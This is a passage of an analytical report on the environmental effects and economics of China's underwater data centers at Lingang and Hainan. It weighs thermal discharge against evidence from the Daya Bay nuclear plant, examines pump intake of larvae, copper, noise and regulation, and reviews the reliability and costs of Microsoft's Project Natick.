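The Daya Bay nuclear power plant, near Hong Kong, is a much larger source of warm water than the data center, but it gives some idea of the long-term effects. It has discharged about 95,000 liters of warm seawater a second since 1993. According to Báo Mới's summary of research by Wang Youshao of the South China Sea Institute of Oceanology, the water there warmed by about 1 degree over 5.5 square kilometers, and the potential fishery yield doubled. But between 1991 and 2004, the weight of animals living on the seabed fell from 318 to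 45 grams per square meter, and the number of species fell from 250 to 177.

These numbers seem to show that warm water feeds fish and kills life on the seabed. The original papers support a weaker conclusion.

The figure of 5.5 square kilometers must be a forecast of the area that the plant would warm by 1 degree, because *Multivariate statistical analysis of water quality and phytoplankton characteristics in Daya Bay* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2006) takes it from a 1991 publication, two years before the plant began to discharge. The paper also gives the temperature of the discharged water as 65°C, which can't be right. Warming the discharged water by about 40 degrees would take roughly four times the heat that the plant has to get rid of. A rise of about 10 degrees fits much better.

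The doubled yield was calculated with a formula. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *The primary production and potential fishery production in the sea area*, estimated the growth of phytoplankton, the drifting algae at the base of the food chain, from chlorophyll, water clarity and day length. They assumed that 15% of the energy passes from each level of the food chain to the next and that people can sustainably catch half of the resulting fish. For 45 square kilometers around the plant, this gave a sustainable catch of 140 tonnes a year before the plant opened, 280 in 1994–95 and 360 in 1998.

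The calculated yield doubled because the estimated growth of algae doubled. Peng and colleagues did not measure an increase in actual catches. Tang and colleagues cite long-term data showing that catch rates in the bay kept falling, and suggest that clams on the seabed were eating much of the extra food.

Warmth may not explain the extra algae. Growth increased most in winter, more than fivefold between January 1993 and January 1995, but Peng and colleagues give the same average surface temperature, 19.3°C, for both months. They credit the warm discharge with raising growth but write that the winter increase needs further study.

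The loss of seabed life is better evidence of harm. *Ecological environment changes in Daya Bay, China, from 1982 to 2004* (2008), a later paper by Wang's team, reports a drop of 86% near the nuclear plants. Across the bay as a whole, the weight of seabed animals hardly changed, from 123 grams per square meter in 1982 to 127 in 2004. A general decline therefore can't explain the drop near the plants, which probably had a local cause.

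Heat could explain the change in seabed life, but so could chlorine, construction and the pumps. A second nuclear plant, Lingao, opened nearby in 2002, so the 2004 survey reflects the discharge from both plants. Seabed life is also patchy, so comparing two years can exaggerate a trend if one survey happened to sample a dense bed of clams.

The bay's ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus, two nutrients that algae need, also rose from 1.4 in 1985 to 49 in 2004. Wang and colleagues found the densest algae near a harbor and fish farms, where nutrient levels were high, and almost the lowest density at the station near the nuclear plants. In *Long-term variations in fish community structure under multiple stressors*, Kui Zhang attributes the changes in the bay's fish to a combination of human pressures, including overfishing, habitat loss, pollution and warming.

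*Changes of Water Temperature and Harmful Algal Bloom in the Daya Bay* reports that the average surface temperature rose 1.1 degrees between 1983–1993 and 1994–2004. Harmful algal blooms, which had appeared only in spring and autumn, began to occur all year. If the 1.1 degrees apply to the whole bay, the first nuclear plant can't have caused most of the warming. Even with no exchange of water with the open sea, the plant's heat output of about 4,000 megawatts, spread over the bay's 600 square kilometers, would keep the surface only about 0.2 degrees warmer.

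Evidence from elsewhere makes it more likely that warm water caused some of the seabed damage. Leng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 58 articles and found that warm discharges generally reduce the number and diversity of seabed animals. The losses were greater when the discharge was much warmer than the sea and when the sea was already warm. In cold water, some discharges increased the number of animals.

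### How does Lingang compare?

The table shows Lingang's discharge scaled up to the full 24-megawatt plan and to the 500-megawatt project that its partners have agreed to pursue. The last column is calculated from the 5.5 square kilometers (550 hectares) forecast for Daya Bay, assuming that the area warmed by 1 degree grows in proportion to either the heat or the flow.

| Site | Flow, liters per second | Heat | Area at least 1°C warmer |
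|---|---|---|---|
| Lingang, 2.3 MW | 150 | 3 MW | 0.4–0.9 hectares |
| Lingang, 24 MW | 1,600 | 32 MW | 4–9 hectares |
| 500 MW project | 33,000 | 670 MW | 90–190 hectares |
| Daya Bay nuclear plant | 95,000 | about 4,000 MW | 550 hectares |

The Daya Bay nuclear plant discharges over 600 times as much water as the Lingang facility and about 1,300 times as much heat. Scaling by these ratios suggests that Lingang warms an area of sea about the size of a soccer field, extending some 35 to 55 meters from the outlet. The real area is probably smaller, because Lingang has open water and strong tides, whereas Daya Bay is sheltered.

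The evidence from Daya Bay therefore suggests that today's facility could harm seabed animals close to its outlet, if warm water reaches them, but gives no reason to expect it to change the wider ecosystem. The 500-megawatt project could affect more than the seabed near its outlets, since its flow would be a third of the nuclear plant's. Releasing that water through many outlets in fast-moving water would do less harm than releasing it through one large outlet in a bay.

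Kshetri worries about the combined effect of many underwater data centers. Meeting a tenth of the growth expected in China's data centers by 2030 would take 870 facilities of Lingang's present size. Together they would release at most 2,700 megawatts of heat, less than the first Daya Bay plant releases alone. Spread along the coast, they would probably have little effect on the sea as a whole, but each would create a warm patch, and developers might cluster them near big cities and wind farms.

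Existing industry already warms the sea far more than the Lingang data center would. Tang and colleagues report that China used 66 billion cubic meters of seawater directly in 2012, mostly to cool power stations. That is about 14,000 times what Lingang would pump in a year. But a small addition of heat can still harm waters that other industries have already damaged.

### What about heat waves and oxygen?

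Conditions near the outlet are probably worst during a marine heat wave, a period of unusually high sea temperatures. During one, the water leaving an underwater data center would be even warmer and hold less oxygen, which could harm aquatic life, according to a 2022 paper cited by Scientific American.

The sea off Lingang is probably about 28°C in an ordinary late summer. If a heat wave raised it to 31°C, the discharge would leave the pipe at 36°C. The facility would add the same 5 degrees as in March, but animals already near the highest temperature they can survive would be much less able to tolerate it. In March, when the sea is around 9°C, some of the same animals might even do better in the warmer water.

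Warm water holds less oxygen. Coastal seawater in contact with the air holds about 6.6 milligrams per liter at 28°C and 6.1 at 33°C, a drop of about 8%. Cold-blooded animals also need more oxygen in warmer water. Their use roughly doubles for every 10 degrees of warming, so 5 degrees raises it by about 40%. For an oyster next to the outlet, the extra demand is therefore a bigger problem than the lost oxygen.

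Farther away, both effects become small. Warming water by 1 degree reduces the amount of oxygen it can hold by less than 2%. In Daya Bay, Wang and colleagues recorded average oxygen levels between 6.6 and 7.1 milligrams per liter from 1999 to 2002, above the 6 that China requires for its cleanest class of seawater. But the water right beside the nuclear plant's outlet could have held less than these averages.

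The sea off the Yangtze is more vulnerable than most. Fertilizer from the river feeds large blooms of algae in summer. When the algae die and sink, bacteria use up oxygen breaking them down, which leaves some of the deeper water offshore with too little for fish. Strong tides should protect the shallow water at Lingang from the worst of this, but a larger facility farther out would need monitoring for oxygen as well as temperature.

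HiCloud could reduce the risk by running fewer servers during a heat wave or sending some of their work to a data center on land. It could also pump more water, but that would draw in more larvae.

### What do scientists think?

The view of John Abraham, a mechanical engineer at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, best fits these numbers. According to Báo Mới, he thinks that the discharge probably can't warm a large area much, but that a rise of 4 to 5 degrees could seriously affect marine life near the pipes, especially in summer.

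Stephen Watson, who studies ecosystems at Plymouth Marine Laboratory in Britain, warns that the heat could change the behavior or biology of nearby species. Like Abraham, he is most concerned about animals that can't leave. A barnacle stays where it settled as a larva, while a fish can swim out of a 50-meter-wide patch of water in about a minute.

Andrew Want, a marine ecologist at the University of Hull, told AFP that the heat could attract some species and drive others away, and that there isn't enough research yet to know. More fish near a vessel would be poor evidence that the sea around it is healthier, because they may have come from somewhere else.

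Shaolei Ren, who studies computing at the University of California, Riverside, told AFP that "thermal pollution" from data centers of a megawatt or more needs more careful study. The Lingang data center is above that threshold, so a test on a small pod in the Pearl River isn't enough to show how Lingang's warm water affects the sea.

MyPortal's *Το πρώτο υποβρύχιο κέντρο δεδομένων στον κόσμο ξεκινά τη λειτουργία του στην Κίνα*, a Greek summary of a Guardian article, reports that some other scientists consider the risks to marine ecosystems manageable but want more monitoring, which is close to Abraham's position. The scientists mostly agree that the effects of one small facility would be local, but it remains an open question how much evidence China should gather before building bigger ones.

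### Could the heat harm Vietnam and the Philippines?

IANS reports a much stronger claim, that heat from China's underwater data centers is likely to harm neighboring countries such as Vietnam and the Philippines. Its report draws on an article by Jeanette Tong in The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine. Tong assumes up to 1 megawatt for each of the 100 modules planned off Hainan, which gives 100 megawatts of heat. She argues that this could noticeably warm tens of thousands of cubic meters of seawater within an hour.

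In an hour, 100 megawatts can indeed warm about 88,000 cubic meters of seawater by 1 degree. But that is a block of water 35 meters deep, the depth of the Hainan modules, and only about 50 meters long and 50 meters wide. HiCloud has built only a few of the 100 modules.

The sea off Shanghai absorbs roughly 150 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over day and night and all seasons. The Lingang facility's 3 megawatts equal the sunlight absorbed by about 2 hectares of sea, or three soccer fields. Farther south, where the sun is stronger, 100 megawatts equal the sunlight absorbed by about half a square kilometer of the South China Sea, which covers around 3.5 million square kilometers.

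The heat would also have to travel far to reach another country. Vietnam's coast is roughly 300 kilometers from the Hainan site, and the Philippines are about 1,000 kilometers away. A current of 0.1 meters a second would take about five weeks to reach Vietnam. On the way, the warm water would keep mixing with cooler water and losing heat to the air. A layer 10 meters deep loses about two-thirds of its extra heat in 12 days, so any warming left on arrival would be too small to measure.

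Tong also objects in principle to one country using a shared ocean as a "free heat sink". The same objection applies to every coastal power station cooled by seawater, most of which release far more heat than China's underwater data centers.

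## What else could harm marine life, and who checks?

Apart from heat, the biggest risk to marine life at the Lingang facility is probably its pumps, which take in fish eggs and larvae for as long as the servers run. Paint, noise, cables and construction also have effects. But the site is in a wind farm with more than 50 turbines, according to Knapp, so one more steel structure adds little. Most of the evidence comes from other structures, because outside scientists don't seem to have published measurements from either Chinese facility.

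### Eggs and larvae in the pumps

The estimate of 47,000 young fish lost a year is based on one egg or larva per cubic meter of seawater, which may be far too low for this coast in summer. A summer 2022 survey used in the Shanghai Water Authority's report on Sheshan Island found 50.5 fish eggs and 6.25 larvae per cubic meter. At full flow, Lingang's pumps take in about 13,000 cubic meters of water a day. If eggs and larvae are as dense there, the pumps would take in about 650,000 eggs and 80,000 larvae a day.

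If all the fish eggs and larvae drawn into the pumps die, the loss is equivalent to about 10,600 young fish a day, or nearly a million over a three-month summer. This estimate uses the survival rates Chinese assessors use, which assume that 1% of eggs and 5% of larvae would otherwise have become young fish.

This is a high estimate, since the pumps may run below full flow and some animals may survive them. Sheshan is also well north of Lingang. The season matters a great deal, and surveyors at Sheshan found no eggs or larvae in March 2025. Small coastal fish commonly lay 10,000 to 20,000 eggs each, so a summer's intake would equal the spawn of about 3,000 to 6,000 females, which is probably a small loss for a whole fishery.

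Finer screens would help, but many fish eggs are only about a millimeter across, and a mesh fine enough to stop them would clog quickly in silty water.

### Paint and copper

The Lingang data center's anticorrosion coating contains glass flakes, according to an AFP report carried by TerraDaily. Such flakes overlap like roof tiles, so water has to travel farther to reach the metal. Structures in the sea can also have antifouling paint, which often uses copper to keep off barnacles and other animals.

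Stephen Palumbi, a marine scientist at Stanford University, and Hu Zhenyu, the Chinese institute director, warn in Báo Mới that antifouling paint can flake off over time. Palumbi asks whether the pieces could drift onto beaches, or whether fish could eat them and pass them up the food chain. According to the project's approval document, the anticorrosion layer does not affect the sediment, but this claim concerns a different coating and doesn't address Palumbi's questions about fish and beaches.

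The amount of paint lost is probably small. A vessel 14 meters wide and 10 meters tall has about 750 square meters of outer surface, and half a millimeter of paint on it would weigh roughly half a tonne. If 1% flaked off each year, the vessel would lose about 5 kilograms of paint, most of which would sink because epoxy is denser than seawater.

The cooling pipes could release more copper than the paint. China Daily describes a heat exchanger with copper pipes. If it has 500 square meters of copper surface, a plausible size for this much heat, and loses a hundredth of a millimeter a year, it would release about 45 kilograms of copper annually. That would add about 9 micrograms to each liter of discharged water. Surface water around Sheshan averaged 2 micrograms of copper per liter in March 2025, and China's limit for its cleanest class of seawater is 5. Mixing with four times as much seawater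 would bring the discharge down to about 4 micrograms per liter. A copper-nickel alloy would corrode more slowly, so these figures are only a reason to test the water at the outlet.

### Sediment from construction

Many experts list disturbed sediment among the risks of underwater data centers, according to MyPortal. Fine particles can clog fish gills and interfere with embryo development, and disturbed mud can use up oxygen or release old pollutants.

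Shanghai's assessors count harm wherever construction adds more than 10 milligrams of sediment per liter of water. Following national guidelines, they estimate that 5% of fish eggs and larvae die just above that threshold and 50% die above 100 milligrams. For adult fish, the estimated death rate ranges from 1 to 20%.

Assessors of a wharf extension described by the Chongming District Government expected pile driving to push about 0.12 square kilometers of water over the threshold, and they judged the effect minor. They estimated the area fairly crudely, by drawing a line 100 meters out from the piles. Lingang's piles probably had a similar effect over a similar or smaller area.

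The sea here is already muddy. At Sheshan, suspended matter at the surface ranged from 24 to 106 milligrams per liter across stations in one survey, so an extra 10 milligrams per liter is well within what local animals experience. Once the work stops, strong tides disperse the remaining sediment.

The pumps could easily do more damage than the construction did. Assessors expected the rock dumping at Sheshan to kill about 12 million fish eggs. At the same egg density, Lingang's pumps would take in that many in about 18 days.

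### Noise and magnetic fields

w.media lists noise and electromagnetic interference among the concerns about underwater data centers but gives no measurements of either.

Pumps and fans vibrate, and a steel hull passes the vibration into the water. Transformers in China hum mainly at 100 hertz. The ones at Lingang stand on the platform, so their hum reaches the sea mostly through the platform's legs. One of the three dominant fish in the Sheshan survey was a croaker. Croakers call with low drumming sounds, which a steady hum could drown out nearby. But water 10 meters deep over soft mud carries sound below roughly 100 hertz poorly, so the lowest part of the noise should fade quickly.

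Offshore wind turbines give a rough idea of how much noise to expect. Jakob Tougaard and colleagues compared published measurements in 2020 and found that a running turbine is at least 10 to 20 decibels quieter than a ship in the same frequency range. A data center's pumps could be louder or quieter than a turbine, but Lingang is close to one of the world's busiest ports, and ships probably make most of the underwater noise there. Construction was probably the loudest period, if the crew hammered the piles in. Hammering can injure fish close by and disturb porpoises kilometers away, but for one platform it lasts only days.

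The power cable is less of a worry. Cables could affect sharks and rays, which find prey by sensing weak electric fields, and other animals that navigate by the Earth's magnetic field. A single wire carrying Lingang's 38 amperes at 35 kilovolts would produce a magnetic field of about 8 microteslas a meter away, roughly a sixth of the Earth's. The real field is much weaker, because a submarine cable for alternating current holds three conductors whose fields largely cancel. Milton Love and colleagues studied cables of the same voltage off California and found similar communities of animals around powered and unpowered cables.

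### Do the modules help fish?

Knapp reports HiCloud's claim that schools of fish gather around the Hainan modules and shelter there from strong currents. This is plausible, since fish gather around wrecks, oil platforms and turbine foundations worldwide. SlashGear's *China's Underwater Data Center Is Doing A Lot More Than Just Computing* notes that underwater data centers may act as artificial reefs in the same way.

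Marine biologists have argued for decades about whether artificial reefs produce fish or only attract them. A reef adds fish to the sea if a shortage of shelter or food was holding their numbers down. If fishing or a shortage of larvae was the limit, existing fish just move to the reef, where boats may catch them more easily. A ban on fishing around the structure can protect the fish that gather there.

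There is good evidence that some structures do produce fish. Jeremy Claisse and colleagues estimated in 2014 that oil platforms off California produce more fish per square meter of seabed than any other marine habitat they compared. Those platforms are much taller than anything at Lingang, and young rockfish settle on them in large numbers. Off Shanghai, the main fish in the Sheshan survey were the croaker and two kinds of anchovy, which live in open water or over mud, so a shortage of hard shelter probably doesn't limit their numbers. The case for production is stronger in Hainan's tropical waters, which have more reef fish. But the benefit HiCloud describes, shelter from currents, is at least as consistent with attracting existing fish as with producing new ones.

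Animals that settle on the hull could add some food. On Sheshan's rocky shore, such animals average about 208 grams per square meter, according to the figure the assessors used. At that density, the Lingang vessel's 440-square-meter side wall would carry about 90 kilograms. The seabed under its 160-square-meter floor would hold about 10 kilograms at Sheshan's average for summer 2023. But barnacles don't replace the worms and clams that live in mud, and antifouling paint weakens the reef effect by keeping animals off the hull.

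Microsoft used cameras to record marine life around its Natick vessel, and SlashGear found no sign that HiCloud does the same at Hainan. Even with cameras, researchers would need to count fish before and after installation, both at the site and at similar places without a module, to tell whether the module harms marine life.

### Invasive species

James Rix, who heads property firm JLL's data center business in Malaysia and Indonesia, told w.media that underwater data centers could bring invasive species. He is not a biologist, but the mechanism is real. Ships carry larvae around the world in their ballast water, and many of these larvae need a hard surface to settle on. On a muddy coast, platforms and turbine foundations can serve as stepping stones.

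Surveys of Belgian wind farms found that non-native species made up a much larger share of the animals near the waterline than of those deeper down. The risk of such species settling is therefore greater at Lingang, whose legs cross the waterline, than at Hainan. The warm discharge could also help tropical species survive Shanghai's winter. Warm-water barnacles have lived in British docks heated by power stations. But the nearby turbines and huge port already give non-native species plenty of places to settle.

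### Taking it all out again

Knapp says HiCloud's facilities could operate for up to 25 years. Crews then have to lift out the vessel and either pull up the piles or cut them off below the seabed. This stirs up sediment again and kills most of what has grown on the steel. If the refrigerant is one of the common fluorinated kinds, which are strong greenhouse gases, crews also have to recover it before opening the pipes.

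Microsoft showed that removal is manageable for a small vessel. Its Natick vessel came up covered in algae, barnacles, sea anemones and sea urchins, and the team cleaned it with pressure washers on shore. Lingang's vessel is much larger and stands on piles. Chinese law requires the holder of an expired sea-use right to remove structures that could pollute the sea or obstruct other projects, so the holder could argue that some of the steel can stay.

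### How China approves such projects

A developer in Chinese waters needs both the right to use that area of sea and an environmental approval. A coastal restoration project in Fengxian, a Shanghai district on Hangzhou Bay, shows how a developer gets the right to use the sea. According to the Shanghai Water Authority, the applicant commissioned a sea-use assessment in March 2023, experts reviewed it on May 25, and the city government approved the project on June 21. Work began nine days later. This was a public project with an environmental purpose, and a commercial one may take longer.

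The assessment covers currents, sediment, wildlife, other users of the sea and whether the project fits official plans. The applicant commissions it, in this case from a state oceanographic center, so the expert review is an important check.

Assessors also put a price on lost wildlife. For the changes to the Fengxian project, they estimated a permanent loss of 121 kilograms of seabed animals, valued it at 10,000 yuan a tonne and multiplied the result by 20 years. The compensation came to 24,200 yuan for a project costing about 620 million yuan, an amount so small that it gives a developer almost no reason to change a design.

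A change in a project's area, location or use requires a new application. Lingang's second phase would probably need one if it takes up more sea, and regulators could then ask for measurements from the first phase before deciding.

Gizmodo's *China Turns On the World's First Underwater Data Center* suggests that the Chinese project faced stricter scrutiny than similar American proposals, but doesn't explain how. The Shanghai environment bureau announced in November 2023 that it would pilot bolder reforms of environmental assessment in Lingang to support the district's development. It is unclear whether those reforms affected the data center.

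According to Báo Mới, Hu's main criticism is that environmental assessments concentrate on construction and neglect operation and removal. The comparison between pumps and rock dumping supports him, because a data center that pumps seawater for decades does most of its harm after it is built, whereas a breakwater like the one at Sheshan does most of its harm during construction.

### What outsiders can check

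Nearly all the information about the Chinese facilities' effects on marine life comes from the developer or from forecasts. HiCloud reports the small temperature rises and the fish around the Hainan modules, and says it monitors the water there. The conclusions about sediment and discharge at Lingang come from documents prepared for the project's approval. Independent scientists have studied power stations, cables and platforms, and their findings help in estimating the data centers' effects but can't confirm them. MERICS says the effects on marine ecosystems are understudied, particularly during heat waves.

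Báo Mới mentions no monitoring requirement in its account of the Lingang documents. Even a published assessment may not include this information. The Shanghai Water Authority's public version of the Fengxian report marks the sections on fisheries, water quality, marine life and follow-up monitoring as omitted.

Poor disclosure is common in the industry, as Eric Masanet pointed out about Amazon and Microsoft. He wants operators of underwater data centers to publish their energy use and environmental effects so that regulators and local communities can judge them. An outside scientist would need at least:

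- hourly flow and temperature at the intake and outlet for a full year, with temperatures at several distances and depths
- monthly counts of eggs and larvae entering the pumps, and of how many come out alive
- the ingredients of each coating, and the levels of copper and chlorine in the discharge
- sound recordings at several distances, with the pumps on and off
- surveys of fish, seabed animals and non-native species at the site and at similar spots elsewhere in the wind farm, including any from before construction
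- the removal plan, and who will pay for it

HiCloud almost certainly already records the flow and temperatures to run the cooling system, so it could publish them at almost no cost.

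## Can it be kept running, and does it pay?

Microsoft showed in an experiment off Scotland that servers can run on the seabed for two years with very few failures. It is less clear that anyone can make money this way. The electricity that the Lingang facility saves is worth little compared with the cost of building at sea, and AI companies often want to replace their hardware sooner than a sealed vessel easily allows.

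### Project Natick

Microsoft's experiment, Project Natick, grew out of a paper written for an internal ideas event in 2013 by Sean James, an employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. Microsoft started the project in 2014 and ran a small test vessel about a kilometer off the Pacific coast of the United States from August to November 2015. The vessel had a PUE of 1.07.

The main trial used a steel tube 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters wide, about the size of a shipping container. It held 12 racks of standard Microsoft servers and drew 240 kilowatts. On June 1, 2018, crews lowered it 36 meters to the seabed off Orkney, a group of islands north of the Scottish mainland.

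The team filled the tube with dry nitrogen at normal air pressure and sealed it. If a server failed, they took it offline and didn't repair or replace it. For a commercial version, Microsoft proposed to run each vessel for up to five years, raise it, fit new computers and put it back, for a total life of at least 20 years.

Orkney was a hard test because, according to Microsoft, tidal currents there reach 9 miles an hour (4 meters a second) and storm waves can be more than 60 feet (18 meters) high. Lowering the vessel took a full day of unusually calm weather, and so did raising it on July 9, 2020. Microsoft network engineer Chakri Thammineni and his team worked on a new network design that kept the servers connected during the retrieval.

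### How reliable were the servers?

Microsoft also ran a control group of 135 servers in an ordinary data center. Over the 25-month trial, eight of those failed (5.9%), compared with six of the 855 under water (0.7%), according to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. This matches Microsoft's claim that the underwater failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land.

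Microsoft says the vessel held 864 servers, in 12 racks of 72. The figure of 855 may leave out nine servers that weren't part of the comparison, but neither Microsoft nor DCD explains the difference. Six failures come to 0.7% of either number, so the difference hardly matters. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* gives eight failures out of 855, which would make the rate on land only about six times as high. Eight is probably the number of failures in the control group.

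The one-eighth figure is imprecise because it is based on only 14 failures. The difference is very probably real, since a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 trials if servers at both sites were equally likely to fail. But the 95% range for the ratio puts the failure rate on land at about 2.5 to 30 times the rate under water.

This calculation also assumes that servers fail independently. The control group filled only a couple of racks, so a shared problem, such as an unstable power supply, could have caused several of its eight failures.

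The trial can't show why the underwater servers did better, because several conditions differed at once. Microsoft's researchers suspected that the main reasons were the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into equipment. DCD also cites the steady temperature outside the vessel. An operator on land could fill a sealed room with nitrogen and keep people out, so the result is stronger evidence for sealing servers than for putting them underwater.

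The result may not apply to AI servers either. Natick's servers used less than 300 watts each, a small fraction of what a server with eight high-end AI chips draws, and such chips break down fairly often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days. That is a yearly rate of about 9% per chip, so more than half of all eight-chip servers would have at least one fault within a year. Restarting the machine clears some faults, but others require a technician to replace a part.

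### Why did Microsoft stop?

In 2024, Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's cloud operations, told DCD, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world." She said Project Natick had worked and that Microsoft would apply elsewhere what it had learned about vibration and its effects on servers. In a separate statement, the company said it had no data centers in the water but would keep using Natick as a research platform.

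Walsh gave no specific reason, saying only that the company's research had become "very focused". An expert interviewed for ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thinks servicing was the obstacle, since technicians already complain about servers in tanks of cooling liquid on land. eeNews Europe's *Microsoft cans subsea datacentre project* points to Microsoft's shift in research toward generative AI.

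Both explanations are plausible, and small size may be a third. Natick's team thought that offering the full range of Microsoft's cloud services might take a dozen or more linked vessels. Twelve would draw about 2.9 megawatts, a little more than the Lingang facility, but Microsoft now builds sites of hundreds of megawatts.

Ben Cutler, who led Microsoft's Project Natick, said in 2020 that, according to his economic model, the underwater servers were well above the reliability needed to match the cost of servers on land. Microsoft's withdrawal isn't evidence that the technology failed, but the company would probably have built more of them if the whole business case had been that good.

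### New chips every year or two

Natick's approach works best if the owner is willing to leave the same servers in place for five years. That was reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, but Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. A company competing to train the best models may want to replace its chips after one or two years, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

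Many customers keep their hardware for longer. An observer cited by w.media puts the useful life of most IT equipment at three to five years, and older AI chips can still run finished models after they are too slow to train new ones. A sealed module suits those customers better, but even they gain little from a vessel that could keep servers healthy for 10 or 20 years, because they would replace them long before then.

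The vessel may not suit newer hardware. Nvidia's recent rack-sized systems need liquid cooling and draw 120 kilowatts or more, at least ten times as much as a rack at Lingang. The vessel has room for 192 racks, but the facility's 2.3 megawatts could run fewer than 20 of these systems. Crews would first have to install new pipes and power cables. An operator on land faces the same conversion, but can bring the parts by truck and rebuild one room while the others keep running.

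Roy Chua, founder of the research firm AvidThink, makes a similar point in Fierce Network's *China’s HiCloud goes under the sea with new data center*. He expects cutting-edge hardware to remain difficult to service because replacing, upgrading or repairing it under water takes specialized marine operations.

### Repairs at Hainan and Lingang

A serious repair at Hainan could require a barge with a large crane to lift a 1,300-tonne module, and w.media adds that some jobs might need a salvage team. Raising Natick's much smaller vessel took a day once the sea was calm and the barge had arrived. For a Hainan module, the whole job could easily take weeks, and every server inside would be off during that time, including the hundreds that still worked.

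Su Yang, HiCloud's general manager, said in 2025 that the company's Hainan facility had had no server failures and had needed no on-site maintenance.

This would be an unusually good record. The facility's first two modules have room for about 1,000 servers. If they were full, about seven servers would fail in two years at Natick's underwater rate, and about 56 at the rate of Microsoft's control group. But the modules may have been partly empty, or HiCloud may count only failures that interrupted a customer's service. Wang and Chen report a claim by HiCloud's founder, Beijing Highlander, that underwater data centers are more reliable than those on land. Su's statement is weak evidence for that claim because it lacks the number of servers, the length of time and a definition of failure.

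No failure or repair figures for Lingang seem to be public. Its platform is meant to make repairs much easier, and Caixin Global reports that the design drastically cuts maintenance costs. A crew boat can cover the 10 kilometers from shore in about half an hour. If technicians can climb down to the server levels, they can swap a broken part much as they would on land.

Technicians still have to get onto the platform safely. Crew boats that serve wind farms usually stop transferring people when waves reach about 1.5 meters, so in bad weather a ten-minute repair could wait for days. The operator can reduce the problem by keeping spare servers running and having technicians fix several faults in one visit. It might also share boats with the neighboring wind farm.

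If people regularly enter the Lingang vessel and it contains ordinary air, it lacks both conditions that Microsoft's researchers thought had protected their servers. It could therefore have about the same failure rate as a data center on land, and technicians would have to travel farther for each repair. Easier access is probably still the better choice for AI servers, which need more attention than Natick's did.

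### Storms, cables and security

Typhoons are a danger at Lingang. In September 2024, before construction began, Typhoon Bebinca came ashore there with winds of about 42 meters a second, the strongest storm to hit Shanghai in 75 years. Engineers know how to build for such winds, as the turbines around the site show, but the facility's first typhoon season in operation was the summer of 2026, so it has little record of operating through typhoons.

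The Hainan modules are deep enough to escape ordinary waves, but typhoon waves can have periods of 12 seconds or more, and at 35 meters these still move the water about half as fast as at the surface. Natick's vessel got through two Orkney winters at nearly the same depth, which is good evidence that a well-anchored module can survive.

A storm could also cut off the power. Wind turbines usually shut down when the wind exceeds about 25 meters a second, so in a typhoon the Lingang facility would have to use the grid or its backup diesel generators. James Rix of the property firm JLL told w.media that underwater facilities have no emergency generators of their own. A generator needs air, so it can't run inside a sealed module. Lingang could keep one on its platform, where, unlike a generator on land, it could still supply power if the cable to shore broke.

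Ships' anchors and fishing gear cause most damage to submarine cables worldwide, and Lingang is near some of the busiest shipping lanes. To repair a cable, a ship has to find the break, lift both ends and splice in a new length. This often takes weeks for a data cable and can take months for a power cable. The Lingang data center has a second power cable that should keep it running if one breaks, unless the two lie so close together that a single dragging anchor could cut both. The optical fibers matter just as much, because customers can't use servers that have no data connection.

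Beijing Highlander's 2025 half-year report to investors (*2025 年半年度报告*) describes a security system for underwater data centers that combines radar on shore, patrols by unmanned boats and sensors on the seabed. The company also plans regular maintenance and emergency procedures. Researchers have found that sound can disrupt submerged servers, a threat that Fierce Network also mentions.

### What does it cost to build?

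The planned 1.6 billion yuan for 24 megawatts works out to about 67 million yuan per megawatt. Data centers on land in China commonly cost very roughly 20 to 50 million yuan per megawatt, excluding servers. The underwater design therefore seems to cost from about a third more to about three times as much.

HiCloud hasn't published a breakdown of its figure, so the comparison is uncertain. The figure might include some servers, which would make the structure itself cheaper, but it can't include a full set of high-end AI servers. The facility would need about 2,400 of those to use 24 megawatts, and at roughly 2 million yuan each they would cost 4.8 billion yuan, three times the whole budget.

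If the first phase cost as much per megawatt as the full plan, it cost about 150 million yuan. It probably cost more, because it included the cables and the onshore control center, which the second phase can share. HiCloud would also have learned from its first attempt. But Beijing Highlander warns its investors that weather and sea conditions can delay construction, and idle ships and crews are expensive.

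### What are the savings worth?

The claimed electricity saving for the existing facility is worth about 4.5 million yuan a year at the tariff Caixin reports, about 0.75 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The table compares this with the value of other savings. The prices for water and land are rough guesses, and the last row shows what HiCloud would gain by buying directly from the wind farm.

| Saving at 2.3 MW | Amount | Value in yuan |
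|---|---|---|
| Electricity, as the developers claim | 6.0 million kWh a year | 4.5 million a year |
| Electricity, against a new site with a PUE of 1.25 | 1.8 million kWh a year | 1.4 million a year |
| Fresh water, at 5 yuan a tonne | 40,000 tonnes a year | 0.2 million a year |
| Land, at 1,000–3,000 yuan per square meter | 1,800 square meters | 2–5 million, once |
| Cheaper wind power, if bought directly | 20 million kWh a year | over 7 million a year |

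The claimed electricity saving is worth about 3% of the estimated construction cost each year. Saving water, the most publicized benefit, is worth almost nothing to the operator at these prices. The saving on land is also small, although it would be larger in a city center, where land can cost many times as much as on Shanghai's industrial outskirts.

A cheaper electricity contract would save more money than seawater cooling, but a data center on land could get one too.

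For the full 24 megawatts, the claimed saving of 61 million kilowatt-hours a year is worth about 46 million yuan. Building on land would cost 400 million to 1.1 billion yuan less, using the range above, so the electricity savings would take about 9 to 24 years to cover the difference. HiCloud expects its facilities to last up to 25 years, so on the developers' figures the project might just pay off.

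The finances look much worse when the comparison is with an efficient new site on land. If the underwater facility uses only 4 to 12% less electricity, the full plan saves 7 to 20 million yuan a year, and even the cheapest case takes 20 years to pay back. These figures exclude interest and the extra cost of working at sea. A large crane vessel can cost several hundred thousand yuan a day, so a single ten-day job could use up most of the existing facility's claimed annual saving.

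Better reliability could be worth more than cooler water. About 0.3% of Natick's servers failed each year, compared with 2.8% of the control group. For every 100 million yuan of servers, that difference would prevent losses of up to 2.5 million yuan a year, or less if a cheap spare part can fix most faults. An operator gets this benefit only if its vessel matches Natick's results.

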